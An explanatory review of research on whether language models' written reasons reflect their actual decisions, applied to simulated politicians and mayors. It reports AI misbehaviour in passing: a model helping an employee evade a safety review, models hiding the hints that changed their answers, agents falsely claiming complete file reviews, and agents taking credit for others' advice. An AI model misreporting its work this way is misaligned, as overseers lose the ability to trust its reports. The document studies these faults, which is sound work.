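In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Political decisions often involve this kind of choice between people, so the result for moral dilemmas is probably a better guide to policy simulations than the overall average.

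Questions from tidy datasets also leave out much of what can influence a model in a long prompt. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to real user conversations and other prompts, then edited the prompt and reran it to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. After the agent renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread it in only one run. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review, and the agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

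Researchers studying reasoning models found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought. They were looking for surprising behaviour, so such cases are probably less common in general. But they may be more common in role play, because role prompts are full of phrases like "direct, honest, and bold". Such a phrase could influence a simulated president's decision to order an air strike, but the president is unlikely to give it as a reason.

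### Naming the change that would reverse a decision

Another way to test a model's self-knowledge is to ask what would have changed its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. A model first classified a text, for example by labelling a film review as positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible to make itself give the opposite label. The researchers gave it the edited text and checked whether the label changed.

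Larger models succeeded much more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size was associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher. The larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label.

This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. An edit that turns a glowing review into a harsh one would change almost any competent model's label, so a large model may succeed because it understands reviews. To tell self-knowledge from an understanding of reviews, one model would have to write edits for another, as in the swap of explanations between model families.

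In one version, the model had to identify the key evidence for its label before editing. This made its edits smaller and closer to what people had marked, so the explanations were more plausible. But the edits also changed the label less often, so the explanations were less faithful.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

None of these tests shows when the model made its decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examines this, and is the strongest evidence here that models often decide before they reason. The researchers had five small open models reason in writing before answering four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a claim about sports is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts.

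The researchers used a probe, a simple test that reads information from a network's activations. They built it in four steps:

1. They ran the model on 500 questions and noted whether each final answer was yes or no.
2. For each question, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". At that point the model had not yet written anything.
3. They averaged the activations for the "yes" questions and for the "no" questions, and subtracted one average from the other: w = μ_yes − μ_no. The result is a direction that leads from "no" to "yes".
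4. For each of 500 new questions, they measured how closely the model's activations pointed in that direction. The closer the match, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes".

The probe's score (AUC) is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

They also took 50 correct replies for each model and task and changed the reasoning. In one test they replaced it with "..." and had the model answer immediately. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the wrong answer.

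| Type of question | Probe score before reasoning | Answers that changed without the reasoning | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

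(The ranges cover the five models.)

For anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote a word, and the answer rarely changed when the reasoning was missing. Both results fit the after-the-fact view. Yet misleading reasoning reversed more than half of these answers in every model. The models had an answer from the start, but a written argument could still change it.

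In normal use, a model writes its own reasoning, which will usually support the answer it was already likely to give. The misleading arguments show that written reasons can change an early answer, but not how often they do so when nobody interferes. Removing the reasoning likewise shows only that the model could answer without it. The model may still have used the reasoning when it was there, just as someone who can add up a bill mentally may still use the figures on paper.

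### Pushing a model towards the other answer

A probe might pick up something that merely accompanies the answer. To test whether the direction w influences the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and added α × w to its activations at every token after the prompt. A positive α pushed it towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They increased the strength in steps of 2, up to 20 or until the output became unreadable. For comparison, they steered at the same strength in random directions at right angles to w.

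For every model and task, pushing along w changed more answers than pushing in a random direction. The difference was clearest in the two largest models. Strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if they reduced the model to guessing.

The written reasoning often changed along with the answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the "yes" the researchers were pushing it towards. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

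Neat excuses like the one about Messi were a minority. In a random sample of 200 changed answers, a judging model found 47 in which a false premise led logically to the wrong answer, and 40 in which true premises didn't support the answer. In 108, the premises were false and the answer didn't follow from them, so the steering had probably damaged the model's reasoning in general. The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, and they accept that part of the effect may have come from this rather than from changing an earlier decision.

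In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the decision whether to act, which is more like the decisions in a simulation. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, received a request and a list of tools (programs they could run) and decided whether to use one. A probe predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with a score above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

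At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11 and 79 percent of the decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of steering. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model only had a tool for setting the volume. Without steering, it explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it considered the same problem, decided that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Its reasoning looked like an attempt to work out what the user wanted and showed no sign of the steering.

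However, steering changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first. On one set of requests, steering it towards using a tool worked in 62 percent of cases with reasoning and 29 percent without. This suggests that steering altered the reasoning, which then helped change the decision. The longer text may also simply have given the researchers more tokens at which to steer the model.

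The two studies disagree about how far this applies to reasoning models. Cox and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS 20B. Steering barely affected it, and their probe did much worse on it, except with anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out their answers mostly in the written reasoning. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering tests because its architecture, which sends each token through only part of the network, needs a different technique. The steering may have failed for that technical reason.

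### Hidden reasoning and the explanation in the reply

A reasoning model produces two accounts of its decision, the chain of thought and the explanation in its final reply. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, using eight small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They first collected cases in which a model changed its answer after a change in the prompt, such as a hint that most students had chosen A. Another model then checked the replies for three faults:

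- **Self-disagreement:** the chain of thought arrives at one answer and the reply gives another.
- **Post-hoc rationalisation:** both give the same answer, but the explanation misrepresents how the model got there, for instance by presenting a guess as a calculation.
- **Withholding:** neither account mentions the hint or other change that altered the answer.

All the models had these faults. The two smallest showed self-disagreement in more than 30 percent of the cases. The written reasoning did not determine the answer in those cases, which counts against the view that stated reasons help make the decision. But the researchers looked only at cases where the model had already been inconsistent, so the rate for ordinary replies is probably lower.

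Post-hoc rationalisation matters more for simulations, because in a log that keeps only the reply, the guess would look like a considered judgement. Keeping the chain of thought would expose some of these cases but not all, since the chain of thought can itself be a rationalisation, as the steered request for "Baby Shark" shows.

The researchers also told models to keep their output within a token limit. The share of Qwen3-8B's output devoted to reasoning fell from 78 to 33 percent, and the model mentioned the hints less often. A modeller who limits the length of replies to save money may therefore lose some of the most useful evidence about why the model acted. However, a shorter text has less room to mention anything, so the drop in mentions doesn't show that the model was hiding more.

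### Reasons that change a housing vote

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how written reasons affect models' answers to a policy question. They had models play American residents with a given party and housing situation, such as a Republican who owns a home outright. Each simulated resident considered affordable housing either an eighth of a mile or two miles from home, then stated how strongly they supported it and how they would vote in a referendum.

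Three models answered 90 matched prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a short reason, and a short reason followed by a choice. Each prompt produced four answers, so there were 360 comparisons for each model and format. The table shows how often the answer differed from the one the model gave when it only had to choose.

| Model | Changed when the reason came after | Changed when the reason came first |
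|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

A reason written after the choice can't have affected it, so the middle column shows roughly how much answers vary by chance or because the prompt mentions a reason. That variation is small for Gemma, so nearly all of the 35.3 percent must come from writing the reason first, and every one of those changes made the resident less supportive of the housing. For Phi, the reason itself may account for only about 9 points, and its answers shifted in both directions almost equally.

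This is good evidence that written reasons can affect decisions. But the experiment varied whether the model wrote a reason first, not what the reason said, so it doesn't show that the reasons are accurate. Suppose a simulated homeowner writes "I am worried about traffic" and then votes against the project. Writing a reason first may have changed the vote, but a sentence about property values might have had the same effect. To test the stated reason, the researchers would have to replace it with another, or say in the prompt that the project would bring no extra traffic.

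The content of the reasons doesn't clearly explain the changes in support either. Phi mentioned distance 34 percentage points more often when it wrote its reason first, yet its average support hardly changed. Gemma mentioned distance only 14 points more often, and its support fell the most.

A reason can help produce a decision even if it is based on a mistake. For example, a simulated minister might misread the unemployment figure and cut a tax because of it.

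The result also means that a modeller who asks for reasons can change the simulation's outcome. Adding a "reasoning" field before the action may lead a simulated town to reject housing it would otherwise have accepted. Cai and colleagues did not test these three formats with people, so nobody knows which is closest to how real residents would answer.

### When the decision comes first

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement between these studies. In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, reasoning barely changed Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on anachronisms, from 87.4 to 87.8 percent, and the probe could predict the model's answers in advance almost perfectly. On logical deduction, reasoning raised accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent, and the probe's predictions were worse. Reasoning tends to justify an answer the model already has when it can answer at once, but is more likely to help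 produce the answer when the task takes several steps.

Choosing a tax rate that balances a budget over five years is probably similar to the logic problems. But many political decisions are hard because people disagree about values, and they may need few steps of calculation. The closest task here is judging whether an action is socially acceptable. Reasoning didn't make Gemma 2 9B more accurate at that task, and the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly for all five models. A simulated leader's decision to condemn an invasion may likewise be settled before the model writes any justification.

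Output order matters too, as the GPT-4 agents that set a meat tax suggested, but writing the reason first doesn't guarantee that it helps make the decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, a probe predicted the decision at the prompt stage with a score of 0.997. With reasoning on, the decision was hard to predict through most of the reasoning, and the score rose sharply only at the end, to 0.976. Esakkiraja and colleagues, by contrast, could usually predict a decision before the reasoning began. Modellers would therefore have to test the model and task they use.

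Also, once the program has discarded the reasoning that produced a decision, the model can't use that reasoning to explain the decision later and has to guess, as in the secret-choice test.

Larger models generally explain themselves better. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain rose steadily with size among Qwen3 models, but they found no clear trend among commercial ones. Size seems to help less when values are involved. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 model an inconsistency score of 0.52 and the largest 0.10, where 0 means that changing the setting made no difference. When they compared models' stated opinions with the actions the models chose, all eight models scored between 0.31 and 0.41, and the larger ones did no better.

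A larger model can also solve more problems without writing anything down. On logical deduction, the probe predicted the answers of the largest Gemma and Qwen models more accurately than those of the smaller ones. A modeller who switches to a more capable model may therefore get explanations that better predict its behaviour, but the model may also make more of its decisions before it starts to explain them.

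## Whether models favour themselves when sharing credit and blame

A simulated finance minister who wrongly writes "My tax cut ended the recession" may overestimate how much her decisions matter in general. If so, she would also blame herself for recessions she didn't cause. Alternatively, she may have a self-serving bias and accept less responsibility when the news is bad. The GPT-4 agent that set a meat tax overstated its influence and blamed itself, so a model can overestimate its influence without having a self-serving bias.

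Overstating one's influence is different from favouring oneself, and the difference is easiest to measure when two parties share an outcome. Suppose two ministers write a budget together, and each states her share of the responsibility for the result. If both are right, the shares add up to 100 percent. If each claims 70 percent of the credit for a boom and 70 percent of the blame for a slump, the shares add up to 140 percent both times. The ministers overstate their influence, but neither favours herself, because each claims as much blame as credit. If each claims 50 percent of the credit for a boom and 30 percent of the blame for a slump, both favour themselves by 20 percentage points, although neither claims more than half.

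### An early test of self-serving bias

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models of the time for 30 biases known from psychology. To test for self-serving bias, they told a model in one prompt that it had succeeded at a task and in another that it had failed. Each time, they asked how far internal factors explained its performance, on a seven-point scale. The score was in essence

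(rating after success − rating after failure) / the larger of the two.

GPT-4o averaged 0.59, about what a model would score by answering 5 after success and 2 after failure. It overstated its influence much less. When the researchers asked for its chance of succeeding at an activity that normally succeeds half the time, it scored only 0.15 for overconfidence.

However, GPT-4o hadn't done any of these tasks. The success or failure was just a sentence in the prompt, so there was no true cause to compare its answer with. A model that expects to succeed at most tasks could also reasonably suspect bad luck when it fails.

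The test also did not compare how the model explains its own results with how it explains other people's. If the model is equally generous to others, it is not favouring itself. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) had three models explain the successes and failures of named people. The explanations varied with the person's gender, race, religion and nationality, but the models generally put success down to effort or ability and failure down to luck or a hard task.

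### A gamble with a partner

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, in which the models share responsibility for outcomes they helped produce. The researchers had 800 Llama 3.3 70B agents play a game in pairs. Deng, Garg and Mobbs had earlier given the same game to 764 people.

The players look for food at nine locations in a line, with a predator at the far end. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. The predator is more likely to attack at the higher-numbered locations, and an attack costs 10 points. The players have to learn the risk from experience. Each agent plays 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. A round with a partner has four steps:

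1. Each agent predicts its partner's choice, then privately chooses a location.
2. The program sends both agents to the midpoint of their choices, rounded up. If one chooses 3 and the other 6, both go to 5.
3. Both agents receive the same gain or suffer the same loss, and see what the other chose.
4. Each agent rates how much credit it deserves for the gain, or how much blame for the loss. It can answer 0 (all its partner's), 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 (all its own). Its partner never sees the rating.

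A short role prompt made each agent bold, neutral or cautious, so that many partners would disagree about how much risk to take. The measure of self-serving bias was

bias = mean self-credit after gains − mean self-blame after losses.

The agents' bias towards themselves averaged 0.031, compared with 0.081 for people. Both figures are reliably above zero, so the agents did favour themselves, but less than half as much as people did. Their bias was small but fairly consistent. The agents differed less from one another than people did, so measured in standard deviations their bias was nearly as large (0.43 compared with 0.48).

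### Which partner claims too much

The averages look different once the partners are separated by who chose the riskier location.

| Who gave the rating | Credit claimed after a gain | Blame accepted after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| People, safer choice | 0.469 | 0.300 |
| People, riskier choice | 0.656 | 0.619 |
| Agents, safer choice | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Agents, riskier choice | 0.656 | 0.568 |

Among people, most of the bias came from the safer partner, who took nearly half the credit for a gain but less than a third of the blame for a loss. Among the agents, the safer ones claimed almost equal shares of credit and blame, while the bolder ones claimed noticeably more credit than blame.

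If two partners' shares add up to more than 1, they have together overstated their influence. The agents' shares add up to about 1.09 after a gain and 1.00 after a loss, so together they claimed too much credit but accepted the right amount of blame. People's shares add up to about 1.13 and 0.92, so they claimed slightly more excess credit than the agents and left some of the blame unclaimed. These sums are approximate because they use averages across all pairs.

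These agents' bias was therefore to claim too much credit for gains. Unlike people, they did not avoid blame, and they did not overstate their influence on every outcome, as GPT-4 seemed to do with its meat tax.

After a loss, the partners' ratings agreed, with the bolder agent accepting 57 percent of the blame and the safer one 43. After a gain, the bolder agent claimed 66 percent of the credit and the safer one still claimed 43. These add up to 109 percent, so at least one partner claimed too much, but it is hard to say which. The midpoint rule gives both choices equal weight, so each partner might deserve half. But the bolder choice made the reward larger, while the safer choice made an attack less likely, and either could be a good reason for taking more credit.

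The role prompt may have contributed to this, because it described the bold agents as seeing risk-taking as worthwhile and feeling able to handle it. An agent described this way might treat a gain as proof that it was right and a loss as bad luck.

People held the risk-taker more responsible after a loss than after a gain, while the agents did the opposite. For each step that a person's choice was riskier than their partner's, the person took about 4 more points of credit after a gain and nearly 7 more points of blame after a loss. Agents took about 5 more points of credit and fewer than 4 more points of blame.

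### Fairness or habit

The agents chose the midpoint of the scale, 0.5, in 74 percent of rounds and never claimed all the credit or blame. On average, an agent used 2.2 of the five possible answers, while a person used 4.0. When both partners had chosen the same location, the agents' average answer was 0.500 for both credit and blame.

The near-equal splits could reflect fairness. An equal split is clearly right when the choices are identical, and the midpoint rule makes it defensible in other rounds too. The agents also moved away from 0.5 sensibly, with the bolder partner taking more responsibility for both gains and losses.

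But the apparent fairness could also come from a habit of repeating earlier ratings. Each prompt contained a table of all earlier rounds, including the agent's own ratings. Language models tend to continue patterns, so a column of 0.5s makes another 0.5 more likely. The agents gave their ratings without any written reasoning, so there is no record of whether they compared the two choices first. Running the game again without the old ratings in the table would show how much of the apparent fairness was repetition.

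The many midpoint answers also make the average bias look small. If these answers were equally common after gains and losses, the whole difference of 0.031 came from the other 26 percent of rounds. In those rounds, the agents would have claimed about 0.12 more credit than blame.

The ratings were a poor guide to how the agents played. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences when choosing a location also tended to show less self-serving bias. This link was weaker in the agents, and it disappeared once Okada and colleagues accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers warn against relying on such self-reports to oversee groups of agents.

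They tested only one model, released in 2024, and it played a forager, not a politician.

### Blaming circumstances or the agent

A test of newer models covers blame but not credit. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of tasks that had gone wrong for unclear reasons. Code might have failed, for example, because the agent made a mistake or because the instructions were vague. Six models judged each record twice, once in the role of the agent that had done the work and once as an outside reviewer. Each time they had to blame either the agent or something outside it.

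In 5 to 31 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of record, a model blamed outside causes when it spoke as the agent but blamed the agent when it spoke as the reviewer. The reverse happened in 1 to 10 percent of cases. Random changes would have gone in both directions about equally often. The records were the same in both roles, so speaking as the agent made the models more likely to excuse the agent's conduct.

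Blame also depended on whether the other party was a human user or another AI agent. With a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 percent of cases and excused itself in the agent's role in 5 percent. With another AI agent, these figures were 42 and 23 percent. A model playing a minister might therefore accept blame when the other party is a human user, but shift it to a minister played by another model.

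Li and colleagues also used questions about financial reports and databases for which they knew the cause of each failure. The agent either had not received the evidence it needed or had received it and reasoned badly. The financial questions also allowed the answer that nothing had gone wrong, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, identified the correct category for 55 percent of them. In about 15 percent of cases, it excused the agent's failure when speaking as the agent but not otherwise.

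That figure is weaker evidence of a spontaneous bias, because the prompts told the model to be a "defensive" executor or a "critical" observer. But the true cause is known here, which is an advantage over the foraging game, where nobody can say what share of the credit an agent deserved.

### Attachment to an earlier answer

A model can also favour itself by sticking to what it has already said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, while "xx" replaced that answer in the rest.

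Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when it couldn't. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though this gave the model no new information about the city. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed an answer it could see.

In a further experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. The prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have given Gemma a reason to ignore the answer. Even so, the result suggests that Gemma had stuck to its own first answer because it was its own.

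Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. The researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed wrong answers 74.5 percent and correct answers 8.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to answers they could see.

The same models gave way too easily when someone disagreed. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

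(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it down to about 0.37, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. A simulated minister might similarly defend a tax cut until a rival objects, then abandon it on weak grounds.

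Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, likewise found that models rate the same action more favourably when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier output. Just telling a model that it wrote something does not have this effect. The layout of a simulation may therefore matter. Drinkall's war simulation puts past actions in a daily briefing instead of keeping them as the model's own replies, which could weaken the bias.

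There is better evidence that models are attached to their own output than that they boast, because the attachment appears in several models and the experiments rule out some simpler explanations. But the two tendencies are different, since a minister can stick to her tax cut without saying that it ended the recession. Her attachment might lead her to claim credit if it made her see any later recovery as proof that the cut had worked, but none of these experiments tested this.

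### Varying role, outcome and cause

These experiments also measured ratings and choices, not speeches. A model that privately rates its share of the credit at 0.5 might still write a victory speech when its role requires one. Real politicians often claim credit by implication, as in "I cut the tax, and the recession ended," and a rating would not capture that.

An experiment on simulated politicians would need to vary three things independently:

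- **Role:** the model is either the finance minister who cut the tax or an analyst who recommended the cut.
- **Outcome:** the economy either recovers or gets worse.
- **True cause:** the simulated economy responds either to the tax cut or to a change in the oil price.

This gives eight combinations. In each one, the model would write a public speech and a private assessment, and rate its share of the responsibility. The briefing would need enough information to identify the true cause. Otherwise the model might make a false claim only because it lacked the figures, as with GPT-4's meat tax.

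Let p(role, outcome, cause) be the share of replies in which the model names its own action as the main cause. When the oil price is the true cause, every such reply is wrong, so

overstated influence = ½ × [p(role, good, oil) + p(role, bad, oil)]

self-serving bias = p(role, good, oil) − p(role, bad, oil).

Suppose the minister claims credit for 60 percent of the recoveries that the oil price caused and accepts blame for 20 percent of the slumps it caused. Her overstated influence is the average of the two, 40 percent, and her self-serving bias is the difference, 40 points. If she took responsibility for 40 percent of each, she would overstate her influence just as much but have no self-serving bias. The runs in which the tax cut is the true cause would show whether she also denies blame for slumps that she did cause.

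The researchers should also ask the model to explain the same results as if a rival minister had been in charge. If it gives the rival just as much credit, it is overestimating what ministers can do rather than favouring itself.

On the role-play view, the minister should show more self-serving bias than the analyst, especially in the public speech. If both show the same bias in their private assessments too, the political role can't be the main reason for it.

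## How to check a claim of credit against the simulation

A researcher can check a simulated finance minister's claim that her tax cut ended a recession by running the same year again without the cut, which nobody can do for a real minister. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, recommend such counterfactual reruns for simulated online communities, where a moderator may want to know whether one toxic comment turned a discussion into harassment. The researcher runs the discussion with and without the comment and compares how often it escalates.

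A rerun tests what an action did to the simulated world, not why the model chose it.

### From a sentence to a rerun

The check has five steps:

1. Extract every claim in the model's text that its action caused an outcome.
2. Look in the log to see whether the action and the outcome both happened.
3. Restore the simulation to its state just before the action, with the same random seed (the number from which a program generates its chance events).
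4. Run it forward many times with the action and many times without it.
5. Compare how often the outcome occurs.

The first step is to set rules for what counts as a claim. The human annotators in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) marked a causal link only if the text stated it as a fact. They ignored hypothetical effects and reports of what other people believed. These rules would exclude "I cut the tax, and the recession ended", which only implies a causal link, so a study of politicians needs a separate category for implied claims.

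The second step is easy to skip, but recent models often fail it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, review collections of files. In 52.8 percent of the 774 runs where the model left at least one file entirely unread, its report claimed a complete review. A program used the log to determine which files the model had seen, and a judging model only classified what the report said. Checks on a simulation can divide the work in the same way, because the log already records whether the minister cut the tax.

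The log may also show that someone else proposed the idea. In *XYEval* (2026), users gave agents misleading advice, and the agents often presented it as their own idea. Phrases such as "I think" became more than twice as common. A minister who calls an adviser's proposal "my plan" claims too much credit, even if the plan worked.

The comparison in the last step can answer two different questions. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the economy recovers with the tax cut, and p₀ the share in which it recovers without it. Goyal and colleagues use

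probability that the cut was necessary = 1 − p₀ / p₁

probability that the cut was sufficient = 1 − (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀).

Suppose the economy recovers in 90 percent of runs with the tax cut and 60 percent without it. The first formula gives 1 − 0.6/0.9, or about 33 percent. If the minister cut the tax and the economy recovered, it would probably have recovered anyway, so she shouldn't say that her cut ended the recession. The second formula gives 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 75 percent. The cut would have led to recovery in three-quarters of the runs that failed to recover without it, so it may still be a good policy.

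The formulas assume that the cut never prevents a recovery. If it sometimes does, they give only the lowest possible values. They also assume that the researcher decides which runs include the cut. Comparing different weeks within one log violates this assumption, because a simulated mayor closes businesses when cases are rising. Closures and high case numbers then appear together, just as high taxes and oversupply did in GPT-4's record of its meat tax.

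### Two causes of one decline

The simulated epidemic of Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan makes a good worked example because its equations are short. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, plays the mayor of a city of one million people and sets a shutdown level each week for a year. In one version of the simulation, people also become more careful as cases rise. Leaving out random daily noise, the transmission rate is

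0.2 × b × g, where g = 1 − 0.8G and b = 1 / (1 + 0.0005C).

G is the shutdown level, from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully shut), and C is the number of daily cases. The factor g is the effect of the mayor's restrictions, and b is the effect of public caution.

Suppose the mayor has shut down half the city's business (G = 0.5) and there are 1,000 cases a day. Then g is 0.6 and b is about 0.67. People stay infectious for 10 days, so early in the epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of people each infected person infects is about ten times the transmission rate. Cases grow if that number is above 1.

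| What reduces transmission | Transmission rate | People infected by each case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 2.0 | Rise |
| Restrictions only | 0.12 | 1.2 | Rise |
| Caution only | 0.133 | 1.33 | Rise |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.8 | Fall |

The mayor is right if she says "Without my restrictions, cases would still be rising", but wrong if she says "My restrictions did it", because cases would also be rising if the public had ignored the danger. A researcher who labels both sentences "credit claim" misses the difference between them.

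The first sentence can become false a few weeks later, so a reader has to check each claim against the week it describes. At 2,000 cases a day, b falls to 0.5, and caution alone brings the number of people each case infects down to 1. Above 2,000 cases a day, cases would fall without any restrictions. A shutdown above 62.5 percent would stop growth without any caution.

Removing one cause at a time is not enough to determine how much credit the mayor deserves. Removing the restrictions raises transmission from 0.08 to 0.133, an increase equal to 44 percent of the total fall of 0.12. Removing caution raises it from 0.08 to 0.12, an increase equal to 33 percent of the fall. This method leaves the remaining 22 percent unassigned because each cause lowers transmission less when the other is already present.

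The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, solves this by averaging each cause's effect over every possible order of removal. If the restrictions are removed first, they account for 0.053 of the fall and caution for the other 0.067. If caution is removed first, it accounts for 0.04 and the restrictions for 0.08. On average, the restrictions account for 0.067 of the 0.12 fall, or about 56 percent, and caution for about 44 percent.

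How the credit divides depends on which outcome is measured, however. If the outcome is whether cases fall at all, both causes are necessary, and the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Removing one cause at a time would make each look fully responsible, so the shares would add up to 200 percent.

The table also holds cases at 1,000 a day, while a full rerun would let them change. Without restrictions, cases would rise until people became careful enough to stop the growth. If we ignore noise and growing immunity, cases would tend towards 2,000 a day without restrictions and 400 with a half shutdown, so restrictions make a large difference to the number of cases.

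The researcher must also decide whether to let the mayor respond to the change. If the researcher removes one week's restrictions and cases rise, the mayor will probably impose stricter ones the next week, and the removed restrictions will seem to have mattered little. Keeping her later decisions fixed measures what that week's restrictions did by themselves. To test a claim about her whole policy, the researcher should remove all the restrictions.

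### What the mayor remembers and writes

The mayor's prompt makes public caution easy to overlook. It lists only the shutdown levels and case numbers from five earlier weeks, which the program picks at random with a preference for recent ones. If cases fall after a shutdown, the shutdown is the only possible cause listed. The prompt also includes an instruction to explain "how changing (or maintaining) the policy affects your case prediction", so a model that names its own policy as a cause is partly following instructions.

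In some runs, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan added a paragraph explaining that people become more careful when cases rise and relax when they fall. With it, the mayor acted earlier, the year's total cases fell by about a third, and her forecasts improved. But the study doesn't compare her explanations with and without the paragraph, so it doesn't show whether she became more willing to share the credit.

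The one explanation they print comes from a run with the paragraph. The mayor wrote it in Week 6, the first week she could act, after a single reported case. She kept the city open, explaining that even a small shutdown would lower cases but at "an unnecessary economic cost". She didn't mention public caution, but one case would hardly cause any, and she had no success to claim credit for yet.

The model's forecasts would be easier to check than its explanations. Each week, the model must predict the number of cases both with no shutdown and with the shutdown it has chosen. The difference is the effect it claims for its policy, and a researcher can test that claim by rerunning the week with the shutdown at zero and at the chosen level. Suppose the model predicts 1,500 cases without the shutdown and 900 with it, but the reruns average 1,100 and 900. The model has then claimed a reduction of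 600 cases when the simulation shows 200, a threefold overstatement. Infections take four days on average to show up as cases, so a one-week rerun captures only part of a shutdown's effect, but the comparison is still fair because the forecasts cover the same week.

In some runs, the program asks the model for ten separate decisions and averages the shutdown levels, but keeps only one of the ten explanations. If nine replies choose 20 percent and one chooses 80, the city gets a 26 percent shutdown, and the log may contain the argument for 80. This would look like an invented justification to a reader, although the model may have explained its own choice well.

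### Keeping chance the same

The daily noise in the mayor's epidemic can raise or lower transmission by up to half, so a single rerun could easily mislead. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) warn in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* that chance can make even a purely helpful measure, such as a vaccine, appear to increase disease.

More runs help, and so does giving both versions the same luck. If Y₁ is the outcome with the action and Y₀ the outcome without it, then

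Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

When the same chance events affect both runs, their outcomes tend to rise and fall together, so the last term grows and the difference becomes easier to measure.

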